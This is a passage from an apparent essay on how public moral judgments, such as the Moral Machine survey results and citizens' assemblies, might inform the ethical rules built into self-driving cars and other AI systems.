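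The car park example is exaggerated. A rule about unavoidable crashes applies only when a car can't stop, and a car moving at walking pace nearly always can. How often such a choice comes up is a question of fact, but if it were once in a hundred million trips, an age rule would hardly affect anyone's shopping. An old person could still object to living under a rule that assigns them less protection, even if it never harms them. People who think only about one child and one pensioner are likely to overlook that objection.

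Jaques also objects to the options visitors are given. A visitor who has to choose between a doctor and a homeless person, and knows nothing else about them, can only choose arbitrarily or from prejudice. A broader view would include other remedies, such as better crossings, guardrails and clear sightlines, and perhaps a random choice in the few cases that remain. The German commission similarly wants engineers to use every technical means of preventing dilemmas.

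Other critics think the dilemmas were the wrong tool. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that researchers who use trolley cases to validate an algorithm misunderstand what such cases are for. A trolley case offers one decision with known results, but real cars make a sequence of decisions in changing and uncertain conditions, as Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* points out.

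Paulo and colleagues partly defend the use of artificial cases. Philosophers compare reactions to two scenarios that differ in a single respect, because they seldom learn much from a reaction to one odd scenario. If most people react differently to the two, that respect probably matters to them. The Moral Machine used many related scenarios, so the same defence could in principle apply to it. Comparing scenarios works for finding out which features influence people, but not for setting a car's weights.

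The objections to asking about single crashes are reasons to distrust people's first judgments, but not to distrust lay people in general. Researchers can instead ask the public about policies, and two studies did this without needing respondents trained in philosophy. When Bigman and Gray asked how manufacturers should program cars and allowed equal treatment as an answer, most respondents wanted cars to ignore nearly every personal feature, which is close to what Jaques and the German commission want. Zilberstein and colleagues asked people to compare the overall results of two ways of allocating hearts.

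However, more reflection may not improve people's judgments. Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who reasons carefully to the conclusion that having children is wrong and humanity should therefore die out, which few people would call an improvement on common sense. Deliberating groups can also fall into groupthink or favour their own members. A more modest aim is to remove known sources of error. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, list ignorance, confusion and bias among these, and propose a method for building human morality into AI, with kidney allocation as their example. Correcting a false belief about how long a patient will live is much less contentious than predicting what someone would think after ten years of studying philosophy.

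### Choices that come before any vote

A designer who accepts majority lay judgment still has to make moral decisions before counting any views. Baum groups these decisions into *standing* (whose views count), *measurement* (how to identify those views), and *aggregation* (how to combine them).

Standing, meaning whose judgments count, can determine the result by itself. If a self-driving car learns how fast to drive from its passengers, the people outside who breathe its pollution have no say. Baum cites a finding that energy use per mile can differ by 13% depending on how such a car is programmed. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and surveys usually leave them out, along with future generations and animals. A vote cannot settle who belongs to the group, because someone must first decide who can take part. For example, women in the United States first gained the vote when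 men voted to give it to them.

Whether the majority favours youth over lawfulness can also depend on whether the designer counts the whole world or only the region where the car will drive. Savulescu and colleagues note that in the Moral Machine's Eastern countries, the preference for sparing the young was weaker than the preference for sparing people who obeyed the law, although it was stronger worldwide.

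Baum mentions a review of 41 studies that measured how much people discount future gains and losses. The annual rates ranged from −6%, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes the future worthless. Some of that range came from the kinds of gains and losses involved, but much of it seems to have come from the methods. A designer who could choose among the methods could justify almost any policy on pollution. The method would also matter for a car learning from an environmentalist who drives fast. The car would learn to speed if it watched her drive, but to save energy if it asked for her views.

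Aggregation is hardest when people hold values they refuse to trade off. If one person thinks nobody may ever pollute heavily and another thinks nobody may ever restrict drivers, each has in effect given one norm infinite weight. A designer can cap the weights so that they can be added, but that misrepresents both people's views.

Baum rightly concludes that designers can't avoid ethical choices by leaving ethics to society. But this is no reason to prefer experts, because someone must also choose the experts, decide which of their statements to use, and settle their disagreements. As Baum acknowledges, a designer who builds in a single moral theory faces similar questions, such as whether future people count. Designers should therefore publish these choices so that other people can contest them.

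Having machines follow public opinion also gives people a reason to manipulate it. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could influence such machines by changing what society values, or even who belongs to society. Some of these efforts would be ordinary persuasion, which a democracy should welcome, so someone would need to judge which efforts are acceptable.

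### Public judgment as one input

Savulescu and colleagues propose a middle course, *collective reflective equilibrium in practice*. It adapts the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a person should adjust their judgments about cases and their general principles until the two fit together. In their version, the public supplies the judgments, and the aim is an acceptable policy on one issue rather than a complete moral theory.

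The procedure starts by screening survey data. Researchers check that answers don't depend on the order or wording of the questions, that respondents understood the case and had time to think, and that the sample represents the population. Where they can, they also compare what people say with what people do. Next, policymakers test the surviving preferences against several serious moral theories and existing guidelines. A preference gains support from each theory it fits, and policymakers discard any preference that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is. Where feasible, citizens' juries discuss the question first, and policymakers consider the juries' conclusions when they deliberate. The resulting policy must still go through the normal democratic process.

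Savulescu and colleagues apply this to three of the Moral Machine's preferences and to one from another study, in which people put those without a disability first even when the disability was mild:

| Preference | Utilitarianism | Contractualism: what would we choose if we didn't know who we would be? | Kantian equality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | For | For | Against | Adopt |
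| Women over men | Against | Against | Against | Reject |
| Young over old | For | Probably for | Against | Deliberate further; perhaps count only large differences |
| People without a disability over people with one | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps for, if the disability is very severe | Against | Gather evidence; perhaps count only severe disability |

The method gives sensible answers on numbers and gender, but two of its steps seem too weak. One is the screening, which let the Moral Machine's data through too easily. Savulescu and colleagues acknowledge that the website's visitors were disproportionately young men, but are reassured that other visitors had similar preferences. However, older people who seek out a website about self-driving cars may differ from other older people. Savulescu and colleagues also rely on the fact that pictures and written descriptions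 produced similar results. The larger problem was that visitors had no option to treat people equally, and Bigman and Gray had already shown that offering one changes the answers. Paulo and colleagues report that 61% of respondents wanted cars to ignore age even after a rewording made clear that somebody would die.

Counting theories is the other weak step. Two theories favour the young and one does not, but if the list had included a second theory based on equal rights, the count would be two against two. Utilitarianism and contractualism are also not fully independent. Savulescu and colleagues cite a finding that people who don't know which position they will occupy often choose as utilitarians would. Agreement between the two theories is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, like agreement among voters who share a bias. The method also provides no way to handle a popular preference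 that some theories support and others reject, and most of the hard cases are of this kind.

Screening out prejudice is difficult because someone has to decide what counts as prejudice. The Moral Machine experiment did some screening in advance by including social status but not ethnicity or religion. If officials discard every preference they dislike, the survey achieves nothing. Some answers can be excluded as unreliable, whatever their content, because researchers can show that they change when the question is reworded. Excluding a stable preference because it denies people equal standing is a moral decision, and it would be more honest to announce such exclusions before collecting the data.

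Citizens' assemblies offer lay judgment without relying on first reactions. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu, in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, compare referendums with collective reflective equilibrium and object that a referendum often gives only a coarse result that leaves out people's reasons. A machine needs those reasons to extend a decision to new cases, just as it needs them to extend a precedent. But small assemblies can leave out minorities. If a group makes up 4% of the population, a jury of 25 people drawn at random has a 36% chance of including none of its members. Organisers can reserve places for such groups, but they must first decide which groups qualify.

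Paulo and Kirchmair, in a 2025 book that Hölzer reviews, also reject relying only on "ivory tower" theory or only on what most lay people think. They try to combine the two with human rights. Hölzer accepts much of this but wants engineers involved too, since a rule is useless if nobody can turn it into software. Hölzer proposes that a car facing a crash should by default brake and not swerve. This requires no judgment about whose life matters more, though whoever is straight ahead still bears the remaining risk.

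Any of these procedures would have to run more than once. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, challenge the usual practice of encoding moral consensus, partly because moral views can improve. A machine that applied the consensus of 1900 would have enforced many rules that people now reject. Regular revision reduces this risk, but only if people can still see and discuss the cases the machine decides for them.

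### Facts and values in the dispute

Some of these disagreements would shrink with better evidence. Researchers could measure how often cars encounter real dilemmas, whether people refuse to buy cars whose rules they dislike, and whether members of citizens' juries give more stable answers after deliberating. The disagreement about disability is also partly factual. People without disabilities, including many doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if they became disabled, and surveys suggest that disabled people are often highly satisfied with their lives. A utilitarian who learned this might stop favouring people without disabilities without changing their values.

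No amount of evidence would settle other disagreements. Two people could know exactly how many years a child and a pensioner each have left and still disagree about whether a car may take that into account, because one thinks the child has more to lose and the other thinks both have an equal claim to rescue. If most people in a survey sided with the child, a legislator could learn how popular a ban on age distinctions was likely to be, but the result would not refute the German commission, which based its ban on equal standing rather than on what most people want.
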